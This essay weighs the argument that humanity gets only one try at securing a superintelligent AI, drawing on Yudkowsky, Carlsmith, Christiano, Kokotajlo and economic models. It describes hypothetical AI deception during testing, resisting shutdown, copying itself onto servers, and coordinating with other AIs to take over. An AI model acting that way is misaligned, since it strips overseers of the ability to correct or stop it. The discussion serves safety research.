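# Whether a Superintelligent System Can Be Secured on the First Attempt

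## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers argue that people will get only one chance to secure the first AI system able to overpower humanity. If that system went seriously wrong, nobody could switch it off, repair it and try again, so its safeguards would have to work the first time they were needed. Most of these researchers also think that present methods are inadequate and that building the system with them would probably end in catastrophe.

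The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts, traces worries of this kind to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing. It also finds that experts today disagree widely. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of this disagreement is about what will happen, but some of it comes from people using the same few words to mean different things.

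### The basic terms

AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Whether either kind of system could overpower humanity also depends on what it has access to and who is prepared to oppose it. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in taking over if it tried.

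A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Carlsmith ties the first one to the moment when AI first holds a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that developers may not notice when that moment comes, and that even if they survive it, the next, more powerful system could also be a critical try. Before the first critical try, developers will have built and tested many weaker systems, and much of the dispute is about how far what they learn from those systems will apply to it.

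The two broad ways to stop a capable AI from doing harm are alignment and containment. Alignment means giving the AI goals that lead it not to cause harm even when it could. Containment means limiting what it can do, whatever its goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and it runs in an environment that gives it the opportunity. Alignment addresses the propensity, while containment mostly addresses the environment, for instance by withholding internet access or permission to spend money.

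*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment with the developers' aims as sufficient but not necessary for control. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will remain controllable by them, though it may well refuse a user's instruction. A system with the wrong goals might still stay under control if the safety measures around it were good enough. The paper cautions that how much a safety measure has to withstand depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers disagree about whether any measure could suffice for a highly capable one. An AI that could take over is by definition one that containment can't stop, so the outcome depends on what the AI chooses to do.

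The control problem is the problem of keeping an AI more capable than people safe and correctable, by alignment, containment or both. Usage varies more for this term than for any other here. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even authors who write at length about losing control seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to software far less capable than a superintelligence, and have long done so.

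The one-try argument concerns a narrower and more severe problem, an irreversible failure, meaning one after which people can no longer restore control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this when it describes loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with recovery "either extremely costly or impossible". But that description also covers failures that allow a second try, since people could try again after an extremely costly recovery. The report also sets aside a slower process, in which people hand over more and more decisions until their oversight has little effect. That may be a serious danger too, but people would have many chances to object, and the one-try argument is not mainly about it.

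### Fail-safe design, and why it might not work here

Engineers seldom rely on preventing every failure. They make systems fail-safe where they can, which means that a system moves to a harmless state when one of its parts fails.

George Westinghouse's automatic air brake for trains is a good example. Air pressure holds the brakes off, and each car carries its own tank of compressed air. To slow the train, the driver lowers the pressure, and air from the tanks applies the brakes. If a hose bursts or a car breaks loose, the pressure also falls, so the brakes go on automatically. The design does not prevent hoses from bursting, but it keeps a burst hose from leaving the train without brakes, as would happen in a simpler design that sends air to the brakes only when the driver wants to stop.

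This works because a stationary train is usually safe, the fault itself triggers the stop, and no part of the train is trying to keep the brakes off.

With a superintelligence, that last condition could fail. The natural harmless state for an AI is "switched off". But if the system has picked up a goal its developers never intended, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could no longer pursue that goal. If it plans well, it may act on that reason by hiding the fault, copying itself to other machines or misleading the people who can switch it off. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may behave alike in these respects. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The safety mechanism then has to work against an opponent that, in the case under discussion, is the stronger party. That leaves no safe state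 to fall back on after a serious failure, so developers have to prevent every such failure beforehand.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *AGI Ruin*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares an AGI to a nuclear core that stays safe only while people actively maintain the right design properties. Its example of something passively safe is a sponge, which is no use for any task that would need an AGI.

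The lack of a harmless state does not by itself make a machine unacceptable. An airliner in mid-ocean cannot simply stop, so its designers use redundancy, such as several engines with independent fuel supplies, to make fatal failures very rare. Without fail-safe design, safety depends entirely on prevention, so the question is how good prevention can be.

The other limit is that the fail-safe is lost only if the system is both able and inclined to resist shutdown. A misaligned system may be too weak to resist, and a powerful one may have no inclination to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research aimed at the second case, keeping AI responsive to human oversight. If that research succeeded, people would again have something like the air brake. But the AI's willingness to be switched off would come from the same training as everything else about it, so a failure in that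 training could remove the fail-safe too.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. Some AI will be able to overpower humanity.
2. A serious failure of that AI would be irreversible.
3. Tests on weaker systems cannot show well enough how that AI will behave.
4. No available safeguard, including other AIs, is reliable enough to make up for this.

Therefore, building such an AI with present methods is likely to end in catastrophe.

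The word "serious" limits the premises to failures in which the AI's power ends up working against people. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) could also make many mistakes that people would survive and learn from, but Yudkowsky insists in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that pointing this out does not weaken the argument.

Many people accept some of the premises and reject others. Carlsmith does not think it obvious that any single AI must eventually become able to take over, and he would like people to work to prevent this by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. He finds it harder to see how to avoid a situation in which a group of AIs could take over together. He also distinguishes two ideas that are often treated as one: that people must succeed the first time, and that they cannot learn enough beforehand from cases where less is at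 stake. The moon landing had to succeed the first time, and it did because engineers had learned enough from safer work. The claim that tests on weaker systems will not be enough therefore needs its own support. Its defenders usually start from the fact that any experiment people can count on surviving is, for that reason, unlike the situation they are worried about.

The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because the finality of a failure makes it more serious but not more likely. In Carlsmith's example, anyone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison, but nobody minds because it almost certainly does not. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, one also needs a reason to expect that an AI built with present methods would turn on people.

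Defenders of the argument do offer such reasons. One version is a four-premise argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which Uuk and colleagues summarise. Dung holds that AI able to disempower humanity by 2100 is feasible, that someone will build it because the actors involved cannot coordinate to hold back, that it will be misaligned because alignment is extremely difficult, and that a misaligned AI will try to disempower people because power is useful for nearly any goal. This argument is mostly about how likely failure is, not the number of tries, and the one-try argument depends on something like it. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy can accept that there is only one critical try and still not be very alarmed.

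Since the premises are claims of different kinds, the evidence for them differs too.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Some AI will be able to overpower humanity | Conceptual analysis of what a takeover would require; what current systems can do; expert forecasts |
| A serious failure would be irreversible | Conceptual analysis of shutdown and recovery; incidents in which people did or did not regain control |
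| Tests on weaker systems cannot show enough | Behaviour of current systems in tests and in use; the history of first attempts in engineering and war |
| No available safeguard is reliable enough | Reliability statistics; mathematical proofs about containment and alignment; studies of AIs set to watch or hunt other AIs |

Strong evidence for one row does little to support the others. For example, a proof that no procedure can verify every possible program has no bearing on whether any AI will be able to overpower humanity.

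Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication, in systems available up to mid-2025. They found none with high external validity, which means they would not confidently extend any of the results from the experiment to real use. They suspect that responsible researchers may never reach that standard for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would be dangerous to run. This supports the premise about testing fairly directly, but it is not evidence that the systems are dangerous or that they are safe.

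### Hard to secure, not yet secured, impossible to secure

People state the conclusion at three different strengths and often switch between them. "Hard to secure" means that securing a superintelligence would take unusual effort and care, but does not rule it out. "Not yet secured" means that nobody currently has a method that deserves to be trusted with a superintelligence, which could be true this year and false in ten. "Impossible to secure" means that no such method will ever exist.

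The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the dated claim. It says that alignment remains an open scientific problem and that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. MIRI's essay is much more pessimistic about the outcome, but it explicitly denies that the problem is impossible. Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he thinks the world is not on course to write that textbook in time. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) does claim impossibility. It argues that AI safety, unlike cybersecurity, must stop every attack, and that nobody can achieve this.

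These claims are easily confused because all of them support caution today, but they imply different next steps. If the problem is merely hard, more money and time are a sensible response. If it is not yet solved, there is a case for waiting until someone solves it. If it is impossible, waiting achieves nothing and the only safe course is never to build the system. The claims also require different evidence. A single method that demonstrably worked would refute both "impossible" and "not yet", but not "hard". A list of failed methods, however long, supports "not yet", but establishing "impossible" takes something closer to a proof.

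Sources also differ on what "secure" means. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker use a standard of 100% security, which nothing ever built has met, so the conclusion that it is impossible follows easily. Yudkowsky sets a much lower standard in MIRI's essay: he would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A system that is impossible to secure by the first standard could still easily meet the second.

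## The argument that there is only one critical try

Most of this argument comes from two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made it briefly in point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster published in June 2022, and at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published in May 2026. He wrote the second essay largely because he thought people in AI safety kept responding to a claim he had never made. "Oneshotness" is his word for having a single try, and Murphy's law is the engineers' joke that whatever can go wrong will.

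In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that alignment has to work the first time anyone runs an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. His examples are an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble a molecular machine it has designed, and one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The threshold therefore depends on what an AI could do, not on how many AIs came before it. Developers can gather all sorts of information from systems below the threshold, because running one badly won't kill everyone, but a bad enough mistake above it would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

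To show how much the number of tries matters, he imagines that people could go back four years and start again every time an AGI destroyed everything. He thinks that within a hundred years they would find out which of their ideas actually worked. Alignment would be just as hard in that world, but people could survive being wrong. He also mentions a second handicap, that nobody has a list of the things that have to go right, so developers may take great care over the wrong ones.

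Yudkowsky argues that stopping at weak AIs would protect a developer from its own systems but not from anyone else's, and that someone else would eventually build a strong one.

### Why a safe test differs from the real situation

The argument is that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so developers have to learn from AIs too weak to cause one. At some point they will apply what they have learned to an AI capable of causing one. They will have seen their safety methods work only on weaker AIs, and those methods will have to work on the stronger one the first time.

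Yudkowsky then argues that developers can't make the two situations alike, because they differ in whether the AI could take over, which is the danger itself. To see how an AI behaves when it could take over, developers would have to give it that ability. Otherwise they can only imitate the situation, and the imitation has to be good enough to fool the AI.

Engineers routinely deal with distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, explains why the shift in this case may be worse than usual. A rocket engineer can replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same mass, because the rocket will behave the same way with either. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine that the spacecraft's software contains a variable that is always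 1 during tests and becomes 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. Much of the other software depends on this variable, and nobody can read the code. Successful tests, however many, would then be little evidence about the first crewed flight. An AI that can recognise a test poses a similar problem, since it can choose to behave differently once the test is over.

The other differences Kokotajlo lists don't require deceit. The new AI may have a different architecture or training process from its predecessors. Developers commonly test several improvements separately, then combine them in one large system and see what it can do. An AI might also change what it wants once many copies of it are working together and arguing about strategy, because they will encounter ideas that never came up in testing. Kokotajlo compares this to the difference between running a car in the workshop for a day and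 driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

### Lending ten dollars to test someone with a billion

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a loan. You can't tell whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars and seeing whether they repay it. Someone who hopes to steal the billion will repay the ten dollars, because otherwise they would lose their chance at the billion.

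How much a repayment should change the lender's mind depends on the ratio of the probability that an honest borrower would repay to the probability that a patient thief would. Both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is also close to 1 and the lender has learned almost nothing. A hundred more ten-dollar loans don't help, because the thief repays those too. The test can fail even if the borrower becomes no cleverer between the small loan and the large one, because the stakes are higher.

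The AI itself also changes between the time it is tested and the time it holds power. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining the philosophers of a Greek city-state trying to choose a dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching, and bigger people hit him when he misbehaves. When he rules, he will have an adult's brain and nobody will have power over him.

The loan comparison is good, but it assumes a borrower who already wants to steal and has the patience to wait. A lender who makes many small loans will catch the impulsive thieves and the stupid ones, because they will pocket the ten dollars. Something similar could happen with AI if systems spend a long period trying to deceive people and doing it badly. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, suggested in 2022 that there would be such a period and that researchers could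 use it to practise.

A sensible lender would look at a borrower's accounts as well as their record on small loans. The nearest equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, which might reveal a bad motive before the AI acts on it. One commenter under *Irretrievability* puts much of their remaining hope in interpretability, since catching the problem early would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replies that the company would carry on anyway, because otherwise a competitor would catch up. Yudkowsky thinks people understand the thinking inside current AIs far less well than NASA's physicists understood conditions in space.

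### Small mistakes inside a large project

A common objection is that people will make many mistakes with AI and survive nearly all of them, so the claim that there is only one critical try must be wrong. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy of composition", the error of assuming that a whole must be like its parts.

His example is a company that makes athletic shoes. The founders can redesign a shoe as often as they want, but they get only one attempt at the business, because at some point the investors run out of money or the key employees lose hope. He allows an exception for billionaires with infinite patience. Similarly, an army can lose many soldiers without losing the war, but a conquered country can't fight the war again.

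Some people think AI will become dangerous gradually, leaving time to react. Yudkowsky replies that an invading army also arrives one battalion at a time, and the defenders can't rebuild their fortifications between battalions. Others propose having several superintelligences keep one another in check. Yudkowsky thinks that plan would fail, but he argues that even a good plan would be part of the single try, because there would be no second plan if it failed. He compares safeguards to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it any lighter, so it falls if they stop working.

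This argument works against somebody who denies that there is only one try, but accepting it commits them to little. If all the research, testing and safeguards count as parts of one attempt, we can't tell whether the attempt is a good one from the fact that there is only one. A first-time founder who has already made forty shoes is in a much better position than one who has made none. The risk can also fall while the underlying difficulty remains, as it has with aeroplanes, which are as heavy as ever but rarely crash.

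### What counts as a try

Some of the disagreement is about the word "first". One forum commenter distinguishes two readings of the claim that people get only one try at AI. It could mean that somebody will one day build the first general AI and everyone will die if it is misaligned, or that the decision to spread AI through society is irreversible.

The commenter expects the claim about the first general AI to be false, because early general systems are too weak to overpower anyone and developers will get a lot of practice on them. This expectation has held up well so far, since AI systems have been fairly general for years and humanity has survived. The commenter adds that if "first try" means the last system built before people lose power, "last try" would be a clearer name. The claim about spreading AI through society is probably true, but it is equally true of electricity and the internet,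 so it isn't a special reason for alarm.

Yudkowsky's threshold is the ability to kill everyone, which isn't quite what either reading describes. He already counts the earlier general systems that couldn't do this as safe experiments. The comment is still a useful correction to the slogan, because people who hear "first try" may picture developers with no experience, when they will have years of experience with systems that resemble the dangerous one to some degree.

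A commenter under *Irretrievability* objected for a different reason. Extinction is always irreversible, so calling it "one-shot" adds nothing if the term only means "irreversible". The commenter asked whether an asteroid on course for Earth, or global warming, would count as a one-shot problem.

The best reply in the thread defines a critical try as an act that itself uses up the chance to try again. If a mission to deflect the asteroid fails, there may be time to launch another, so the asteroid is better understood as a deadline. A shield built close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid reached it, and by then it would be too late to build another. Launching a superintelligence resembles building the shield, since a misaligned one could prevent people from launching a better one later. Global warming mostly isn't a critical try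 by this test, because people can try another policy if one fails.

Kokotajlo treats "first" and "critical" as separate properties, which I find is the most practical way... 

to think about the problem. Being first is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit met conditions that no earlier rocket had met. A capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely to the space station is barely a first try at all, even with new astronauts inside. A try is critical if its failure is already unacceptable. It follows that there are two ways to make a dangerous try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first by running realistic tests and keeping the AI from noticing that they are tests. Or they can make it less critical with layers of monitoring and redundancy, so that people survive a failure.

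He also expects more than one critical try, because if each generation of AI builds the next, an aligned generation can still produce a misaligned successor. Another commenter sees at least three candidates for the first critical try: the whole project of handing AI safety over to AIs, the first moment when existing AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence those AIs eventually build.

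Joe Carlsmith gives the widest definition in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Any action that rests on an assumption can be called a critical try with respect to that assumption if things would go critically wrong were it false. His example is a sip of bottled water. The definition also covers avoiding any failure that a person never wants to happen, since they have to avoid it every time, including the first. People make critical tries all day by this definition, so the label alone is no reason to worry.

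### Learning something and learning enough

The best-known objection is that people can learn about alignment before the critical try. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accuses Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they "can't learn anything about alignment" from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts that there is a critical try but rejects the second claim. He says researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, standards for interpretability to work towards, and unanswered theoretical questions to investigate.

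Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He also thinks no current alignment plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision, and he worries that nothing forces anyone to do that revision. People usually settle technical arguments by seeing what breaks, but a company can probably build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so alignment failures may not show until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

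Marks made a similar objection in 2022, writing that the "first critical try" framing downplays trial and error on systems where failure isn't critical.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky replies that he never said people would learn nothing. He gives the example of the Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost shortly before it reached Mars. Earlier missions had helped its engineers, and without that experience the probe might have failed sooner, but they "had not learned enough" for this one. A commenter defending him argues that his critics keep replacing the question that matters, whether people learn enough about alignment, with the question of whether they learn anything. If Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob misses the point by telling her that she is downplaying the importance of revenue in paying rent.

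Another commenter reread the 2022 text to check whether the critics had misread it. It does say that developers can gather information from weaker systems, but it is extremely negative about how useful that information is. The commenter called Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration ("25% strawman") and Marks's an accurate summary.

The 2026 version is clearer but harder to prove. One useful experiment is enough to refute the claim that people can't learn anything, but showing that they can't learn enough requires estimating how much they will learn, how much of it will still hold for a far more capable system, and how much they will need. Several commenters noticed this. One wrote that the disagreement has to be about how much transfers, and that nothing in the essay could determine that for AI.

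Marks agreed, and argued in the same thread that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. That probability depends on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs, including doing alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting the AIs to do useful work. He thinks the effect of this preparation is large enough that ignoring it would make a forecast substantially worse. Its size depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. He says Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

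*Irretrievability* offers a comparison in place of an estimate. Yudkowsky says that the jump from safe AIs to a superintelligence must be much bigger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and NASA still lost the probe. He thinks the opposite view would sound stupid if said aloud. He is probably right about the size of the jump, but a jump can be enormous in some respects and small in the ones that matter. The most important question here is whether the AI's motives stay the same. One commenter suggests that the real disagreement is about how likely relevant differences are and how many it would take to be fatal. On something like Yudkowsky's view, one is probably enough, while the optimists think either that it would take more than one or that each is less likely to arise.

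In his 2022 reply, Christiano gives reasons to expect that much of what developers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. He thinks the foreseeable ways of building AI don't require one big leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He also doubts that AIs will hide their abilities for long, because training rewards impressive work and so should weed out systems that hold back. Before any AI can do something extraordinary, others should be able to do something slightly less extraordinary. He expects some of those to be able to help with alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous.

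Gradual progress only helps if people can learn about the later steps from the early ones. A commenter who mostly sides with Yudkowsky illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If you are afraid that a bomb of a certain size will set fire to the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful, because every smaller test could be safe even if the full-sized bomb is not. Anyone who relies on gradual progress therefore needs to explain how a problem would show up early.

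The hardest case is deception, which Yudkowsky describes in *AGI Ruin* as an AI behaving well on the surface to mislead its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, he reasons, around half of all the problems will first appear after AIs have begun to hide them. Researchers could try to produce these problems deliberately in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee the problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work later.

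Christiano thinks this argument counts the same risk twice. Researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of any other problems. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. So the fact that deception hides other problems shouldn't much change the overall chance of success. This is a strong reply if people can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly believe they have, the other problems stay hidden and nobody looks for them.

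### One try and the chance of failure

Suppose the argument so far is right and people do get only one try. As with the bottle of water, that is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith extends the point to human extinction with the example of a small scientific experiment beside a supervolcano. Nobody could learn from a mistake that set off a fatal eruption, but the experiment needn't worry anyone if, on the evidence, an eruption is extremely unlikely.

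People sometimes succeed the first time, as they did with the moon landing. The forum post *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that engineers don't have to build a bridge a hundred times to know that it will stand, as long as the blueprints are good enough. Similarly, researchers could try many alignment methods and reject most of them before anyone runs a dangerous AI. A commenter replies that space probes have failed despite brilliant engineers and enormous budgets. The bridge example is also slightly unfair, since engineers trust the blueprints partly because of experience with other bridges. The post's author worries most that somebody will build AGI before the blueprints are ready.

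One commenter on *Irretrievability* argues that having only one try does not by itself make failure likely, since both sides in a war get a single try and one of them often wins. The commenter thinks failure is likely because of the shift from safe tests to the real situation and because the task is so difficult. Yudkowsky discusses the shift at length. The commenter broadly agrees with him about the difficulty but says the essay hardly discusses it.

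Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that stops people from ageing, using the careful methods that get probes to Mars. The engineer would refuse. Those methods start with an idea that science strongly suggests will work, then use years of checking to turn "ought to work" into "works". Nobody has a good enough theory of what a finished immortality virus would look like, so there is nothing to check. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is in the same position or a worse one, since people understand ageing much better than they understand the thinking inside a large language model.

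If he is right about that, failure is likely because people don't know enough, which would be true however many tries they had. Having a single try only takes away the usual remedy, which is to learn from failed attempts.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of success at roughly two-thirds if the only difficulties were one critical try and people's usual over-optimism about their own projects. He expects enough critical tries to push the chance of failure above half. Two would be enough if each had an independent one-third chance of failing, since the chance of passing both would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. He then adds poor understanding, secrecy and, above all, the race between companies. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, the AIs told the chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation without more time, and the chief executive told them to go ahead anyway. With these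 factors included, his estimate of the chance of failure rises to 80% or 90% if the companies keep racing. These estimates are personal judgements, and most of the danger in them comes from factors other than having a single try.

The argument alone establishes that the stakes are as high as they can be and that nobody could repeat a sufficiently bad attempt. Showing that the chance of failure is substantial requires a separate argument. Carlsmith thinks that chance depends above all on how hard it is to give AIs safe motives, and on whether people can learn enough about those motives while the stakes are still low, even if the AIs try to stop them.

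## Whether a failure would have to be irreversible

The second premise of the one-try argument is that people could not recover from a serious failure of an AI able to overpower them. Taken strictly, this is nearly true by definition, since an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would win if it turned against people. How AI might gain such an advantage, and whether people would have a chance to intervene before it did, are still open questions.

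### Four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith divides the advantage into four types, based on how many AIs have to turn against people and how close together in time they have to do it.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. The takeover then requires only that this AI decides to try. People would have no useful time to respond, because if they could still stop the attempt, the AI would not have a unilateral advantage. They have to act earlier, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI. This is much harder if one AI starts far ahead of the others or can pull ahead quickly by copying and improving itself.

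A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and can coordinate to do so. Every AI in the group has to choose to take part, but Carlsmith still thinks this type of advantage is harder to avoid, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to use others. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and a country facing an army run by AI will want one of its own. As people rely on AIs to keep any single AI from taking over, more of the world's power passes through AIs, until together they are stronger than everyone who would oppose them.

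A failure would not have to be irreversible. Software with no goals of its own and tools whose properties people can check could do some of the restraining, and in some fields defence may be easier than attack. AIs meant to oppose one another may also have no private channel for plotting. Carlsmith thinks that cutting such channels could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he expects it to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones in settings people don't understand. People might have plenty of time while the AIs are still reaching an agreement, provided somebody can follow the conversation, but once the AIs act, there is no more time than in the first case.

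The other two types need no agreement between AIs. In a short-term correlation advantage, so many AIs try to seize power within a short period that people can't deal with them all. Events could cause these attempts to happen close together, though it would be very unlikely for every AI to act at the same moment. A war or a natural disaster might make takeover attempts more promising for many AIs at once. One AI's open attempt could also prompt others, which might expect to share in the gains or expect their own position to worsen once people have dealt with the first. Cutting the channels between AIs doesn't prevent this, because they don't need to exchange messages. People would have only that short period, perhaps days, to respond, so they would need to be able to handle many failures at once.

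In a long-term correlation advantage, the same thing happens over a longer period. Carlsmith imagines an AI that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a second AI that later does the same in another country without knowing about the first. People would have to fight both if the escapes were a few days apart, but with six months between them, people might regain full control before the second one started. Enough uncorrected escapes would leave humanity powerless, even if the escaped AIs were fighting each other. This type needs the loosest correlation, which makes it more worrying once it exists, but it is easier to prevent than the short-term type because it gives people the most time.

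This last case is the only one in which people can recover in the ordinary way, by noticing a fault and fixing it before the next one. That is a good reason to distinguish fast failures from slow ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this by treating sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

Carlsmith also compares AIs with people. No one alive could take over the world alone, but some groups, such as an army, could probably take over their own country if all their members cooperated. He asks how much of our comfort with this depends on trusting the group's motives, and whether our other reasons for comfort would still hold if the group consisted of AIs.

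### Why a stronger AI might leave people alive

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) tries to show that an AI that could take everything might still prefer not to, even if most of safety researchers' assumptions are granted. The ASI in the paper gives no weight to human welfare and tries to get as many resources as it can. In the running example, it needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, then weakens humanity's position in four steps.

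In the first model, people can still punish the ASI, for instance by cutting off its electricity or internet access. The ASI trades for zinc instead of stealing it as long as this threat is credible, meaning that people would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it.

In the second model the ASI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production into a rival's territory. Let S be what the ASI gains by taking everything now, T what it gains in each period by taking only a moderate share, and s what it gains in each later period once people have fled. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain today. Robbing people is worth S + δs/(1 − δ) in total, and taking a moderate share for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). The ASI therefore holds back if

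δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the ASI holds back whenever δ is at least one half, so it doesn't need to be especially patient.

In the third model, there are no rivals and people are trapped, but the same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing zinc. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has a stake in the country's output and so taxes it without ruining it. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, since a program with backups has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the near future so that they are easier to shut down, but in this model that training could make a powerful AI more destructive.

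In the last model the ASI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An ASI that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance. It will do this if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as what it could gain by ignoring people. Otherwise it ignores them, and they stay poor.

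Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome needs three things at once: people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the ASI is impatient.

The weak point is the assumption that s is smaller than T, meaning that the ASI's income falls if it ruins people. An ASI that could remove people and run the mines with machines might lose nothing. If s is as large as T, the inequality fails for every value of δ below 1, so no amount of patience protects people. Thompson replies that even an ASI that is better than people at mining would have better uses for its computing power, so it would leave the mining to them. This principle of comparative advantage explains why the ASI might trade with people who are there anyway, but it doesn't show that their zinc is worth more to the ASI than the land and energy they use, or than the risk that they will build a rival.

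Thompson also considers an ASI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might bribe it to stop, and the greater the harm, the harder they would look for something to offer. But looking harder wouldn't give them anything the ASI wants, and somebody would also have to be able to enforce the deal.

The larger difficulty is that people could survive a failure without being able to recover from it. They can still correct the ASI only in the first model. In the third, they live under a ruler they cannot remove, and Thompson extends the logic to slavery, in which the ASI would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that raised their output. This is much better than extinction, and living people keep some chance that things will change, but they can't restore control. The models give a reason to expect fewer deaths from such a failure,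 but little reason to expect a second chance to secure the system.

### What has to fail before harm becomes permanent

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask what would have to go wrong before AI did permanent harm. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: everyone dies; people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation; or people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future. The third could happen without a disaster, if people handed over one decision after another to AI.

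Sienicki and Sienicki then separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent. If p is the probability of a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once it has happened, the risk of permanent loss through a catastrophe is p(1 − Q). For example, with a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards, this risk would be 2%. The risk of reaching a permanent outcome without a catastrophe has to be added to it. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own, and they say that nobody has calibrated the quantities in their framework.

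Between a capable AI and permanent harm they place six barriers.

| Barrier | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI pursues an objective that leaves out something its designers cared about |
| Evaluation | Tests miss an ability that appears only when the AI has certain tools, or managers overrule an accurate warning |
| Containment | Operators grant broad access because it is convenient, or people act on the advice of an AI that has no access of its own |
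| Governance | A company sees the danger but releases the system because it expects competitors to release theirs |
| Intervention | The warning comes too late or reaches people who can't act on it, or they stop one component while others keep running |
| Preservation and recovery | Too few people, too little knowledge or too little working infrastructure survives, or people can't organise what is left |

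The barriers don't have to fail in this order, and one that works can be enough to stop the harm. But several may depend on the same communications network or the same mistaken belief about the AI, in which case a single fault could make them fail together.

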